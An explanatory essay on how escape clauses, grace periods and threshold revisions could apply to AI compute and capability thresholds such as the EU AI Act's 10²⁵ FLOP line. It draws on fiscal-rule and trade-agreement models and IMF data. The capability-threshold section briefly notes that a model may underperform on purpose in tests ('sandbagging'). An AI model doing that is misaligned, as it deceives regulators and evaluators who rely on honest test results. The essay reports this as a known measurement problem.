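# Escape Clauses, Grace Periods and Revisions for AI Compute and Capability Thresholds

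## What thresholds, escape clauses and grace periods are

Several laws on artificial intelligence impose duties on companies that train a model with more than a stated amount of computing. These companies must notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents, while companies below that amount owe much less. Large AI developers have made similar voluntary promises, usually triggered by a level of dangerous ability instead of an amount of computing. A bright-line threshold is a fixed value that triggers duties when it is crossed, without a case-by-case judgment. Anyone who sets one has to decide who may be excused and for how long, how much time companies get to prepare, and what happens when the measurement changes or the threshold becomes outdated. Governments have faced the same decisions for decades in setting legal limits on their own budgets, and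 many of those limits turned out weaker than their drafters intended.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the Swiss open language model of the same name, estimates that training the larger version on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about two thirds of the EU figure. Computing grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so a successor of the same size trained on 23 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold. If the team planning that successor noticed this a few months before the start, it could shorten the run, or it could ask the regulator for more time or for an exemption on the ground that the model is harmless.

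On 23 June 2025, less than six weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, Microsoft sent Germany's economics ministry a position paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. The sender and date appear in the *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), an entry in Germany's public register of lobbying. Microsoft asked for extra time after 2 August for companies that signed the EU's code of practice. It also asked the EU to raise the compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, ideally before the duties started, to exclude the computing used to generate synthetic training data from the count, and to add an optional route based on what a model can do. Any of these changes would have lightened some developers' duties that August, but they are legally quite different requests. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September 2026, according to *Beyond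 Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI models in use.

### Why legislators count operations

Training a model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that make it up. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching the EU threshold would therefore take about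 53,000 such chips running for a week, or 1,000 for a year. In practice it would take more, because chips run below their rated speed during training.

Legislators have no interest in arithmetic for its own sake. They worry about what a model might do, such as help someone break into computer networks, and compute stands in for that. The argument has several links. More training compute lowers a model's loss, meaning the error in its predictions, in a regular way that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring more abilities, and a more able model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails. Heim and Koessler concede that every link is loose and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Their case for it in 2024 was largely practical:

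- A developer can estimate the number before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips anyway.
- The calculation is cheap and yields a single figure.
- A cloud company could in principle confirm the figure without seeing the model or its data.
- A developer that cuts compute to stay under the line will generally end up with a weaker model.
- Compute tracks money. They put the chip rental for a run at the EU line at about $7 million, on an optimistic price, and ten times that for 10²⁶, so a high line spares universities and small firms.

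The argument about evasion has held up worst. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a frontier-level model while staying under the threshold. One is to fine-tune a smaller existing model, and another is to use much more compute when the model answers questions, which no current threshold counts. Training has also changed. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, since later refinement usually added about 1% to the compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* later reported that the compute for reasoning training, a form of that refinement, had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Because reasoning training improves ability a lot per operation, a given compute total is less informative to a regulator than it used to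 be. The practical advantages of timing and cost seem to have held up better. Even Microsoft, which thought the threshold was too low, accepted compute as the most workable measure for the time being.

Legislators can base thresholds on quantities other than compute. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) sort thresholds by whether they measure the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of the model (which includes compute), the model's test results, or its impact (such as its number of users). Other fields of law have long had such thresholds. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision, as do online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it can't get test results until it has a model to test,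 or user numbers until after release. It is hard to impose a duty about handling training data on a company that learns only after release that the duty applied. Bommasani and colleagues nonetheless advise against using compute alone, because it doesn't measure how widely people adopt a model and because better algorithms keep changing what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. If legislators use compute at all, Bommasani and colleagues recommend it as a first filter that is easy to apply. Heim and Koessler had already taken much the same position, proposing that regulators use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use tests of ability to decide which safeguards those models need.

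Those tests call for a capability threshold, a stated level of ability, usually a dangerous one, at which duties or safeguards begin. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all work this way. A capability threshold is much closer to the actual worry than a compute threshold, but much harder to apply. Testers can show that a model is able to do something, but it is harder to show that it is unable to, since a small change in the prompt may bring the ability out. Developers may also pick tests that suit them, and a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer and a regulator could argue for months over whether a model has reached a given level of hacking skill. With compute, they can only disagree about which operations to count, though Microsoft's paper suggests that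 they will.

### Four devices that people confuse

If training the successor to Apertus took 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold, there are at least four ways its developer could still have no extra obligations next month.

An escape clause is a provision that suspends or relaxes a rule for a time in stated circumstances. In March 2020 the EU's finance ministers agreed to use such a clause, which let governments depart from the ordinary budget limits during the pandemic. The verification cost is what the rule-setter must spend to check whether a claimed reason for an exception is true. This cost is close to zero for a pandemic, but it could be very high for a developer's claim that urgent security work leaves it no time for safety tests. An escape clause also needs a correction mechanism, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for what must be done and by when after a breach or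 an exception. An AI law might, for instance, give the developer 90 days from the end of the emergency to complete the tests it skipped.

A grace period is a fixed time after a rule starts, or after a threshold is crossed, during which duties or penalties do not yet apply. Developers don't have to give a reason to benefit from it. The AI Act has more than one grace period. According to EUbusiness, a news site, its duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

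Granting Microsoft's request about synthetic data would have been a measurement revision, which is a later change in the estimate of a quantity, or in the method of estimating it, that can alter whether a model is over the threshold. The Act's preamble includes the computing used to generate synthetic data in a model's total. If that accounts for 8% of the successor's total and the regulator agrees to exclude it, the figure falls from 1.05 × 10²⁵ to 0.97 × 10²⁵, which puts the model under the threshold even though neither the model nor the law has changed.

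A threshold revision changes the legal threshold itself, for example from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. There are good reasons to move it in either direction. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that as chips get cheaper, ever smaller organisations cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Evidence that the models just above the threshold are harmless would be another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours simple proxies because companies can predict how they will apply, and says any legal threshold should be open to change because the field moves fast.

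The result for the developer next month is the same in all four cases, which is probably why the terms get mixed up, but the effects on everyone else differ greatly. An escape clause ends when the emergency does, and a grace period ends on a set date. A new counting method or a higher threshold stays until somebody reverses it and covers every developer, including those who never asked for it. A regulator who raises the threshold because one company is in difficulty has in effect granted an exception with no end date.

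The AI Act also contains a provision that resembles an escape clause but works differently. Crossing the 10²⁵ threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the law treats the model as posing systemic risk unless the developer proves otherwise. The provision doesn't depend on an emergency or a time limit. Instead, the developer argues that compute, a crude proxy, picked out the wrong model. Most people would call this an exemption. The regulator still has to do the work of judging whether the developer's evidence is good.

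### Limits on government borrowing

A government's deficit is how much more it spends than it collects in a year, and its debt is what it still owes from borrowing to cover its deficits. A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt, spending or revenue. The best-known example is the EU's deficit limit of 3% of gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

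Governments are tempted to break such a limit because a tax cut or a new hospital pleases voters now, while later governments and future taxpayers pay much of the bill. Even a finance minister who sincerely believes in low debt can prefer to start reducing it after the election. Recessions make the limit harder to keep. Tax receipts fall and unemployment payments rise, so the deficit widens without any change in policy, and a government that cuts spending to meet the limit is likely to deepen the slump. This is a good reason to allow an exception, but governments can also use it as an excuse to borrow when they don't need to, and the drafters of fiscal rules have spent a lot of effort trying to prevent that.

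Many of them tried to build the allowance into the measurement. The structural balance is the budget balance after removing the estimated effects of the business cycle and of one-off items, such as the sale of a state company. If a government runs a deficit of 4% of GDP in a bad year, and economists estimate that the weak economy accounts for two percentage points, the structural deficit is 2%. That estimate depends on the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. Economists can't observe the second quantity, so they have to estimate it. If they decide three years later that the slump accounted for only one point, the structural deficit for that year rises to 3%, even though the actual deficit is still 4%. A government can therefore meet its rule at the time and later be found to have broken it.

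Fiscal rules and AI thresholds are worth comparing because each sets a numerical threshold for a party that knows more than the rule-setter and gains from crossing it. A finance ministry prepares the forecasts and keeps the accounts. An AI developer knows how many operations it ran and what they were for, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators rely on the figures developers report and have no independent technical means of checking them. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which led to widespread "null compliance". Many countries responded to this gap in knowledge about budgets by setting up a fiscal council, an independent public body that checks budget forecasts and compliance with fiscal rules. The clearest difference between the two fields is that a deficit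 limit forbids larger deficits, while crossing a compute threshold only triggers duties. How much such differences matter is discussed after the fiscal evidence.

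## What economic models say about limits with an escape clause

Economists treat such limits as a delegation problem, in which a rule-setter leaves a decision to someone who knows more about the situation but is inclined to do too much. For instance, a legislature lets a finance ministry decide how much to borrow, although the ministry would like to borrow more than the country needs. Economists call this excess the ministry's bias. The models assume that the legislature can't use money to correct it. If it could, it would charge the ministry for each unit of borrowing, at a rate that cancels the bias, and let the ministry choose the amount. Without payments, it can only choose which amounts to allow.

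### The best limit without checks

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied a person who plans to save but expects to be tempted to spend. This person wants some restraint, but also some freedom in case an urgent expense comes up. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, which amounts to a cap on spending. In an earlier version of the paper, Amador and colleagues also worked out when this minimum is enough on its own, and suggested that their analysis could help with regulation, such as compulsory schooling.

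A numerical example shows why a plain cap does well. Suppose a country's need for extra borrowing in a given year is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1% of GDP. The legislature knows only this range, while the ministry knows the exact need and always wants to borrow 0.2% of GDP more. The legislature's loss is half the square of the gap between the ministry's borrowing and the need, so large errors hurt much more than small ones. With no limit, the ministry borrows 0.2 too much every year, and the loss is always 0.02.

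The best plain cap is 0.8. When the need is below 0.6, the ministry still borrows 0.2 too much, which contributes 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 to the expected loss. When the need is between 0.6 and 1, the ministry borrows 0.8, which is right on average but too much in some years and too little in others. These years contribute about 0.0027, for a total expected loss of about 0.0147. The expected loss would be 0.0158 with a cap of 0.7 and 0.0155 with a cap of 0.9.

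The legislature could also ban amounts between 0.4 and 0.6. A ministry that wanted 0.45 would then choose 0.4, but one that wanted 0.55 would choose 0.6. The average excess in this range would still be 0.2, but it would vary more. Because the loss grows faster than the excess, the average loss there would rise from 0.02 to 0.0217. Amador and colleagues showed that such gaps do harm under fairly general conditions on how likely different needs are.

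Still, the plain cap removes only about a quarter of the loss, and the legislature can't remove much more without finding out what the country needs.

### Adding a check

Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, let the rule-setter do so at a price. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the final version, *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020). Applied to the borrowing example, events in their model run as follows:

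1. The legislature announces which amounts the ministry may borrow without a check, and what it may borrow after a check, depending on the result.
2. The ministry, which knows the need, decides whether to ask for a check. The check reveals the need exactly and costs the legislature a fixed amount.
3. The ministry chooses from the amounts that the rule now allows.

If the ministry exaggerates its need and is checked, it gains nothing, because the check exposes the exaggeration and the legislature can punish the ministry. But it can still gain by taking one of the amounts that don't require a check. The legislature therefore has to design the rule so that a ministry with a need worth checking prefers to ask for the check.

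Halac and Yared prove that the best rule is a cap with an escape clause if checks are cheap enough. The ministry may borrow anything up to the cap without explanation. If the country's need is far enough above the cap, the ministry can ask for a check and then borrow exactly what the country needs. Checking when the need is greatest ensures the right amount of borrowing in those years and stops the ministry from claiming the same large amounts in milder years. Checking every year is never best, because the legislature can allow a small amount of borrowing unchecked and save the cost of a check.

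Suppose each check adds 0.005 to the loss, and the ministry bears none of it. Two conditions determine the best cap and the level of need at which exceptions begin. The cap should equal the average need in the years when it binds, and at the level where exceptions begin, holding the ministry to the cap should cause the same loss as a check. A cap of 0.1, with exceptions for needs above 0.2, meets both conditions. The average need between 0 and 0.2 is 0.1, and a ministry that needs 0.2 but gets 0.1 causes a loss of half of 0.1², which is 0.005. Years without a check contribute 0.0003 to the expected loss. The ministry asks for a check in the other 80% of years, which adds 0.004. The total is about 0.0043, less than a third of the loss under the best plain cap.

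The same conditions give the best rule for other checking costs:

| Cost of a check | Best cap | Exceptions for needs above | Share of years with an exception | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.089 | 91% | 0.0009 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.0043 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 72% | 0.0081 |
| just under 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.0147 |
| over 0.02 | 0.8 | no exceptions | 0% | 0.0147 |

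In this example, Halac and Yared's proof that no other kind of rule does better applies only when the cost of checking is below about 0.0013. At higher costs, the table only compares caps that allow exceptions with caps that don't.

The break-even cost of 0.02 is half the square of the bias. The best rule grants an exception in 60% of years when the cost is just below this level, and in none when it is just above. How often governments use an escape clause therefore doesn't show whether it is well designed. When checks are cheap and reliable, the best cap is so low that governments normally ask for an exception. Frequent use is a bad sign if checks are expensive or reveal little. The exact percentages depend on the assumption that large needs are as common as small ones. If most years were ordinary and emergencies were rare, governments would use a good clause much less often.

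### Checking only the middle

Halac and Yared found that when checking costs are somewhat higher, the legislature can sometimes do better by checking medium-sized requests and leaving the largest unchecked. Their construction requires the range of needs to be more than six times the bias, so this example uses a bias of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and a checking cost of 0.006. At that cost, exceptions at the top aren't worthwhile. The best plain cap is 0.9, with an expected loss of 0.0043.

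Now suppose the ministry may borrow up to 0.4, or between 0.8 and 0.9, without a check, but needs a check for anything in between. If the need is 0.45, the ministry would like to borrow 0.55. A check would reveal that it needs only 0.45, and 0.8 is more than it wants, so it settles for 0.4. The rule therefore restrains borrowing in milder years without requiring checks in the neediest ones. The legislature checks only when the need is between 0.5 and 0.7, which happens in a fifth of years, and the expected loss falls to 0.0040.

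It is hard to get the ministry to accept the check. If the need is 0.65, the ministry would like 0.75. It would rather skip the check and take 0.8 than accept the check and get exactly 0.65. So the legislature has to promise it 0.7, knowing that the check will show that 0.65 is enough.

Few legislatures could keep such a promise. Once they had the result, they would grant 0.65, and the ministry, foreseeing this, would skip the check. Halac and Yared therefore also analyse a rule-setter that revises the allowed amounts after seeing whether the ministry asked for a check and what the check found. Checking only the middle then becomes impossible, and a cap with an escape clause is the best rule whenever checks are worth having. This is probably their most useful result for real institutions, since it doesn't require checks to be especially cheap. They reach the same conclusion for a ministry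 that wants as much as it can get, whatever the need.

A legislature that can't keep promises also has trouble deterring requests for a check. With the earlier bias of 0.2 and cap of 0.1, a ministry that needs 0.15 would want a check, since it would get 0.15 instead of 0.1. The rule in the table deters it by punishing ministries that ask when they need less than 0.2. If the legislature won't carry out the punishment once it has seen a real need of 0.15, ministries with needs between 0.1 and 0.2 will apply too. The average need among those that don't apply is then only 0.05, so the legislature will want to lower the cap to 0.05. The lower cap brings in more applicants, and the process repeats until the legislature checks every ministry.

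Halac and Yared suggest that a rule-setter that can't keep its promises may want applicants to bear some of the cost, whereas one that can should make applying free. In the example, if applying cost the ministry as much as the check costs the legislature, about 95% of ministries would still apply. The cost of applying would have to be five times as high, 0.025, to bring the share back down to 80%.

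### When the rule-setter can only punish

The models so far assume that the legislature can forbid an amount outright. In practice, a government can usually break its own fiscal rule and accept the consequences. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) models this situation. Society can't verify how bad the year is or stop the government from borrowing. It can only announce penalties, which have a maximum size and hurt society as well as the government. One such penalty is higher interest rates after a breach, which taxpayers end up paying.

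Halac and Yared prove that the best rule imposes no penalty up to the limit and the largest possible penalty for any breach, because this keeps governments within the limit over the widest range of circumstances. Most people would probably choose a graduated scale, with a small penalty for a small breach. On such a scale, governments in many moderately bad years would breach the limit and accept a moderate penalty, and society would share the harm each time. Their result depends on the penalty harming society as well as the government. If only the government suffered, and society had a wide enough range of penalties to choose from, a graduated scale could bring about exactly the right borrowing every time.

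When the maximum penalty is too weak to hold the government to the ideal limit in every year, society can either relax the limit until the government would respect it even in the worst year, or keep it tighter and accept that the government will break it in extreme years and incur the penalty. The second option is better if penalties are weak and extreme years are rare.

In the earlier example with a bias of 0.2, suppose the largest penalty imposes a loss of 0.045 on both society and the government. The government will then break a cap of 0.8 when the need exceeds 0.9, but it will always respect a cap of 0.9. If all needs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the cap of 0.9 is better, with an expected loss of 0.0155 against 0.020 for the cap of 0.8. Suppose instead that needs above 0.9 are rare emergencies and all smaller needs are equally likely. If emergencies occur in fewer than about 3%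 of years, the cap of 0.8 is better, even though the government breaks it in every emergency.

A breach therefore doesn't prove that the limit was badly set. Halac and Yared also find that stronger penalties should come with a tighter limit, and that breaches then become rarer. A country that improves enforcement without tightening the limit gets only part of the benefit. Halac and Yared note that their rule can be read as an escape clause that lets the government exceed the limit but requires burdensome measures afterwards, as under Switzerland's debt brake. If no outside body can impose penalties, the rule has to be self-enforcing over time, and they show that the penalty for overspending is then a period of further overspending.

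### Escape clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements have the same structure as fiscal rules and a longer record. Each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promises not to raise its import tax, or tariff, on a product above an agreed cap. A member can use a safeguard to exceed the cap if it investigates and shows that imports are seriously harming a domestic industry.

Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, model a tariff cap that a government can escape after a costly investigation verifies the political pressure it faces to protect industries. This pressure varies, and without an investigation only the government knows how strong it is. The government ignores the harm its tariffs do to foreign exporters, so it always wants a higher tariff than would be best for all countries together. Under the best agreement, it can escape only when the pressure is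 strong enough that the gain to all countries together covers the cost of the investigation. The government would prefer to escape under weaker pressure. Beshkar and Bond compare this threshold to the WTO's requirement that injury be "serious".

They also find that the best cap never falls when verification becomes more expensive, and usually rises. Room below the cap can substitute for exceptions above it, so a country needs more room if proving an emergency is expensive. In the table's extreme case, when a check costs just under 0.02, the cap is so low that the ministry always wants to borrow at least as much as it allows. When a check costs just over 0.02, all the flexibility comes from room below the cap. Beshkar and Bond get a similar all-or-nothing result for tariffs when all levels of political pressure are equally likely and the government's wishes move closer to the world's interest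 as pressure rises.

In the actual agreements, room below the cap is far more common than the use of safeguards. Beshkar and Bond found that 54% of about 416,000 product lines across 106 WTO members had tariffs below the cap in 2007. Governments opened safeguard cases in only 0.39% of the lines between 1995 and 2010, and adopted safeguards in 0.16%. Both shares are far below the 60% to 91% in the table, which suggests that investigations are expensive compared with the harm they prevent, or that severe pressure is rare.

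The differences between products fit the model better. A large importer can push down world prices with a tariff, so its interests diverge more from everyone else's, and the model predicts a lower cap and more exceptions for it. In the data, the estimated chance of a safeguard rises from 0.2% for products where the importer has little of this power to 0.7% where it has a lot, or from 0.05% to 1% on another measure of that power. This supports the idea that negotiators weigh room under the cap against exceptions, though it doesn't show that they chose the right amounts of either.

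Agreements can limit exceptions through a cost as well as through verification. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models an escape clause that any government may use for any reason if it pays a cost. Two governments deal with each other over many periods, and in each period domestic firms press for protection with unpredictable strength. If the pressure is mild, the cost exceeds the gain from a higher tariff, and the government keeps to the agreement. If the pressure is strong enough, the government pays the cost, raises the tariff and returns to the agreement in the next period. Its partner tolerates this because it may want to do the same later.

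If the penalty for using the clause is too low, governments will use it all the time and the agreement will achieve little, but if it is too high, a government under severe pressure will abandon the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner show that governments do at least as well with a clause that carries a suitable penalty as they do without a clause, and that such a clause can keep countries cooperating even when they care little about the future. They also argue that it makes agreements easier to reach, because neither side has to fear being stuck with a bad bargain.

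Under the older trade rules, a government that used the main escape clause, called a safeguard, had to negotiate compensation for the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent retaliation. Antidumping duties, which target goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, require no compensation. Governments used the antidumping clause more than two thousand times between 1970 and 2001. Industries brought 92 cases under the American safeguard law between 1975 and 1990, and 13 of those cases led to protection. The two counts cover different places and years, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they fit Rosendorff and Milner's prediction that governments more often use the exception with the smaller penalty.

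A clause with a price is much easier to run, since the institution has to confirm only that the government has paid. But payment shows how badly a government wants the exception, not whether the exception is good for anyone else. Rich governments can also afford it more easily, even when their reasons are weaker.

### The assumptions that matter most

The case for verified exceptions depends on how biased the applicant is, and the models assume that the rule-setter knows this. The break-even cost of a check rises with the square of the bias, so a small error in estimating the bias can change whether checks are worthwhile. If a check costs 0.005, the escape clause removes about 70% of the loss under the best plain cap when the bias is 0.2, but none of it when the bias is 0.1. A legislature that has never measured how much its finance ministry overstates its needs can't tell which case applies.

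Halac and Yared also assume that a check reveals the exact need every time. Suppose instead that an honest check is off by 0.1, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and that the legislature grants whatever the check shows. If the same ministries applied, the expected loss in the main example would rise from 0.0043 to about 0.0083, still well below the 0.0147 of the plain cap. The larger problem is that the legislature deters false claims by punishing applicants whom the check exposes, and with unreliable checks it would sometimes punish honest ones. Halac and Yared expect their results to hold if checks are accurate enough, but they think a very inaccurate check becomes little more than a burden on whoever asks for it.

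Earlier work on a related problem found that a rule-setter gains nothing from being able to commit in advance when the other party can present hard evidence. *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* (Silva, 2020) shows that this holds only because the evidence in those models is perfectly accurate. Silva's setting differs from Halac and Yared's, but his result is a reason to be careful here because it shows that a finding about commitment can depend on the evidence being perfect.

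The most damaging failure is an auditor who doesn't tell the truth. In the models the rule-setter learns whatever the check finds, but a real legislature often relies on an auditor who may depend on the ministry for information, money or reappointment. With the cap of 0.1 and checks that each add 0.005 to the loss, an auditor who confirms any need between 0.2 and 1 that the ministry claims would let it apply every year and get what it wants, up to a limit of 1. The expected loss, including the checks, would be about 0.022, which is worse than having no limit at all. If the auditor gave in only in some years, and the ministry knew in advance which ones, the clause would still do better than the plain cap as long as this happened in less than about 57% of years. That threshold falls as checks add more to the loss. At 0.02 per check it is zero, because the clause then does no better than the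 plain cap even with an honest auditor.

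## Cross-country data on fiscal rules and their escape clauses

In the models, a good escape clause includes a reliable check on the reason for an exception. Many of the clauses governments have written contain no objective test, and many have no end date. The broadest evidence on them comes from a database kept by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) presents its latest version, which covers 123 economies up to the end of 2024.

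### How the database records rules and breaches

The IMF's database includes a limit only if it covers a large share of public finances and the government can't change it every year. IMF staff dropped Nigeria from the latest version because the country revised its deficit and spending targets so often. Because the database leaves out the most flexible limits, the record it shows is probably a little better than the record of all limits. At the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one fiscal rule, most commonly a debt limit combined with a deficit limit.

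For each escape clause, the staff note who can invoke it, whether the law defines the conditions, and whether any condition is numerical, such as a fall in growth of a stated size. They also record how long a suspension may last and whether the government must publish a plan for returning to the limit.

Compliance is harder to record, and Alonso and colleagues use three measures:

- The simplest is the deviation, which is the actual deficit or debt minus the limit, as a percentage of GDP. A positive deviation means that the country is over the limit.
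- An adjusted version counts a country as compliant in any year when an escape clause was active or the government had suspended the rule.
- The last is the judgment of the national authorities or of the IMF staff who follow the country.

A government can have a positive deviation without breaking the law. For example, the Eastern Caribbean Currency Union requires its members to bring their debt down to 60% of GDP by 2035. A member with debt of 72% has a deviation of 12 points today, but it can't miss the deadline until 2035. Many advanced economies have similar medium-term debt targets, so deviations overstate how often they break their debt rules. A government can also break the law while under the limit, by failing to publish a report that the rule requires.

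### How governments use escape clauses

By the end of 2024, more than two thirds of fiscal rules had an escape clause, over twice the share in 2000. Depending on the country, the finance minister or cabinet, parliament, an independent fiscal body or a supranational institution can invoke the clause. In Grenada, Kenya and Mongolia, for example, parliament has to approve the government's decision. The law often names acceptable reasons, such as war, natural disaster or a severe recession, but only some clauses have a numerical trigger. Many clauses don't require a plan for returning to the limit.

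Among escape clauses with a time limit, the average length rose from 1 year in 2000 to 1.7 years in 2024. That average excludes clauses without a time limit, which are the most likely to stay in force too long. Acalin, Alonso and colleagues (2025) find in *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* that many clauses don't specify a duration, and that governments have often extended suspensions by three or four years after the shock had passed.

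The number of countries with an active clause rose and fell as follows:

| Year | Countries with an active escape clause |
|---|---|
| 2010–2019 (yearly average) | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 52 |
| 2021 | 48 |
| 2022 | 38 |
| 2023 | 36 |
| 2024 | 10 |

If every suspension had lasted 1.7 years, nearly all of those from 2020 would have ended by 2022. But the EU kept its common clause active for all 27 members from 2020 to 2023, partly because of the war in Ukraine, and the total fell by 26 the year after. Most of the delay in the table may therefore come from this one EU decision.

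Some suspensions long outlasted the emergency. Panama and Hungary still had active escape clauses in 2024. The eight members of the West African Economic and Monetary Union suspended their common rules in April 2020. The pact that contained the rules then expired, and the members have not formally reinstated it.

Before the pandemic, governments hardly ever used the escape clauses in their fiscal rules. The Bahamas invoked one after a hurricane in 2019, and Iceland did so after its airline went bankrupt. Data on deficits and debt suggest that governments were exceeding their limits without asking for an exception, rather than showing restraint.

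### How often governments exceed their limits

From 2004 to 2024, countries exceeded their deficit limits 47% of the time and their debt limits 44% of the time. From 2009 to 2019, about 20% of advanced economies and 40% of emerging markets failed to meet their deficit limits, while about 60% of advanced economies and 40% of emerging and developing economies failed to meet their debt rules. Fewer than two escape clauses were active in an average year, so they can explain very few of these cases.

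Halac and Yared's argument for tight limits with weak penalties applies only if breaches are confined to rare, extreme years. When governments exceed a limit almost half the time, either the limit is too tight for its penalties or the penalties hardly exist.

In 2020, more than 80% of countries with a budget balance rule exceeded its deficit limit. Five years after the pandemic, about 40% of advanced economies and 60% of emerging and developing ones still exceeded their limits, by a median of 2 to 2.5% of GDP. For a country with a limit of 3% of GDP, that means a deficit of 5 to 5.5%. IMF forecasts imply that about half of the countries over their deficit limits in 2024 will stay over them until at least 2027.

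Alonso and colleagues also estimate how quickly deviations shrink. They use each country's deviation in one year to predict its deviation in the next, allowing for economic growth and the country's usual level. Among countries over their deficit limit, 58% of an unusually large deviation remains after one year. A typical deviation of 1.9% of GDP would fall to 1.1% after one year, 0.6% after two and 0.2% after four. Debt adjusts much more slowly because it is the sum of past deficits. Among countries over their debt limit, 87% of the deviation remains after one year, which implies that half remains after five years and a quarter after ten.

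The deficit estimate is moderately stable. It ranges from about 52% to 70% when Alonso and colleagues add small countries, allow for shocks that hit every country in the same year, or treat growth differently. When they separate out deep recessions, the estimate is about 66% in those recessions and 48% in other years. This difference is consistent with governments putting off spending cuts while the economy is weak, which a well-designed rule would probably allow.

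The estimates measure how fast a country returns to its own average, which may be over the limit. If a country normally runs a deficit 1.5 points above its limit and a crisis raises the excess to 3.4 points, the model predicts that the excess will fall back towards 1.5. A regulator who looked only at the speed of adjustment would call this a recovery, even though the country never complies with the limit.

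Many governments changed the rule instead. Between 2020 and 2024, more than two thirds of countries with fiscal rules revised at least one of them, and nearly half of the countries loosened their targets. Costa Rica changed what counts towards the limit by excluding certain public bodies. The Eastern Caribbean Currency Union moved its debt deadline back by five years, in effect extending the grace period. Either kind of change can improve recorded compliance without reducing debt.

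### Whether limits have an effect when governments break them

A fiscal limit may restrain deficits even if many countries exceed it, so a study of its effect has to look at how deficits move in relation to the limit as well as at how many countries are over it. *National numerical fiscal rules* (Reuter, 2015) did this for 23 rules in 11 EU countries, analysing yearly changes in the distance between the limited quantity and its limit.

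The IMF estimates contain a weak hint of such an effect. Countries over their deficit limit return to their usual position faster than countries under it, which still have 79% of a deviation left after a year. But the difference disappears when Alonso and colleagues allow for possible effects of deficits on growth.

The best-known limit, the EU's deficit ceiling of 3% of GDP, gives clearer evidence. *Bunching at 3 Percent* (Caselli and Wingender, 2018) compared the deficits that EU countries ran after the rule took effect with an estimate of what they would have run without it. There were 20% more yearly deficits close to 3% than in the estimate. Large deficits became rarer, as the drafters had hoped, but so did surpluses. Some governments that would have saved more seem to have treated the ceiling as an acceptable target.

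Governments can likewise come to treat a margin of tolerance as part of the limit. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares each EU country's figures with the EU's limits on the deficit, debt, the structural balance and spending growth, ignoring the exceptions that the law allows. From 2011, the EU treated a country as broadly compliant if it missed its structural balance or spending target by no more than 0.5% of GDP. Over the following years, governments learned that they could use this margin, and the average shortfall among countries that missed those targets moved towards 0.5% of GDP.

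Across all four limits, EU countries complied in slightly more than half of cases between 1998 and 2021. Countries with debt above 90% of GDP complied in 33% of cases, compared with 67% for countries with debt below 60%. Compliance also depended heavily on the state of the economy. In 2007, the last year before the financial crisis reached Europe, more than 80% of members met the deficit and debt limits, but only a few kept spending growth in line with the economy's underlying growth. The boom had raised tax receipts and made their budgets look healthy. A country that meets its deficit limit in a boom may therefore be unprepared for the next recession.

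### Correction mechanisms and fiscal councils

About 40% of countries with fiscal rules had a correction mechanism in 2024, up from 4% in 2000. The share is only about 10% among low-income countries. Most mechanisms take effect after a breach, and a few when debt approaches the limit. Some require only a plan or a report, while others specify the size of the cuts. Most mechanisms that state a goal require the government to return to the limit. A smaller number, including those in Jamaica and Latvia, also require it to make up for past overspending.

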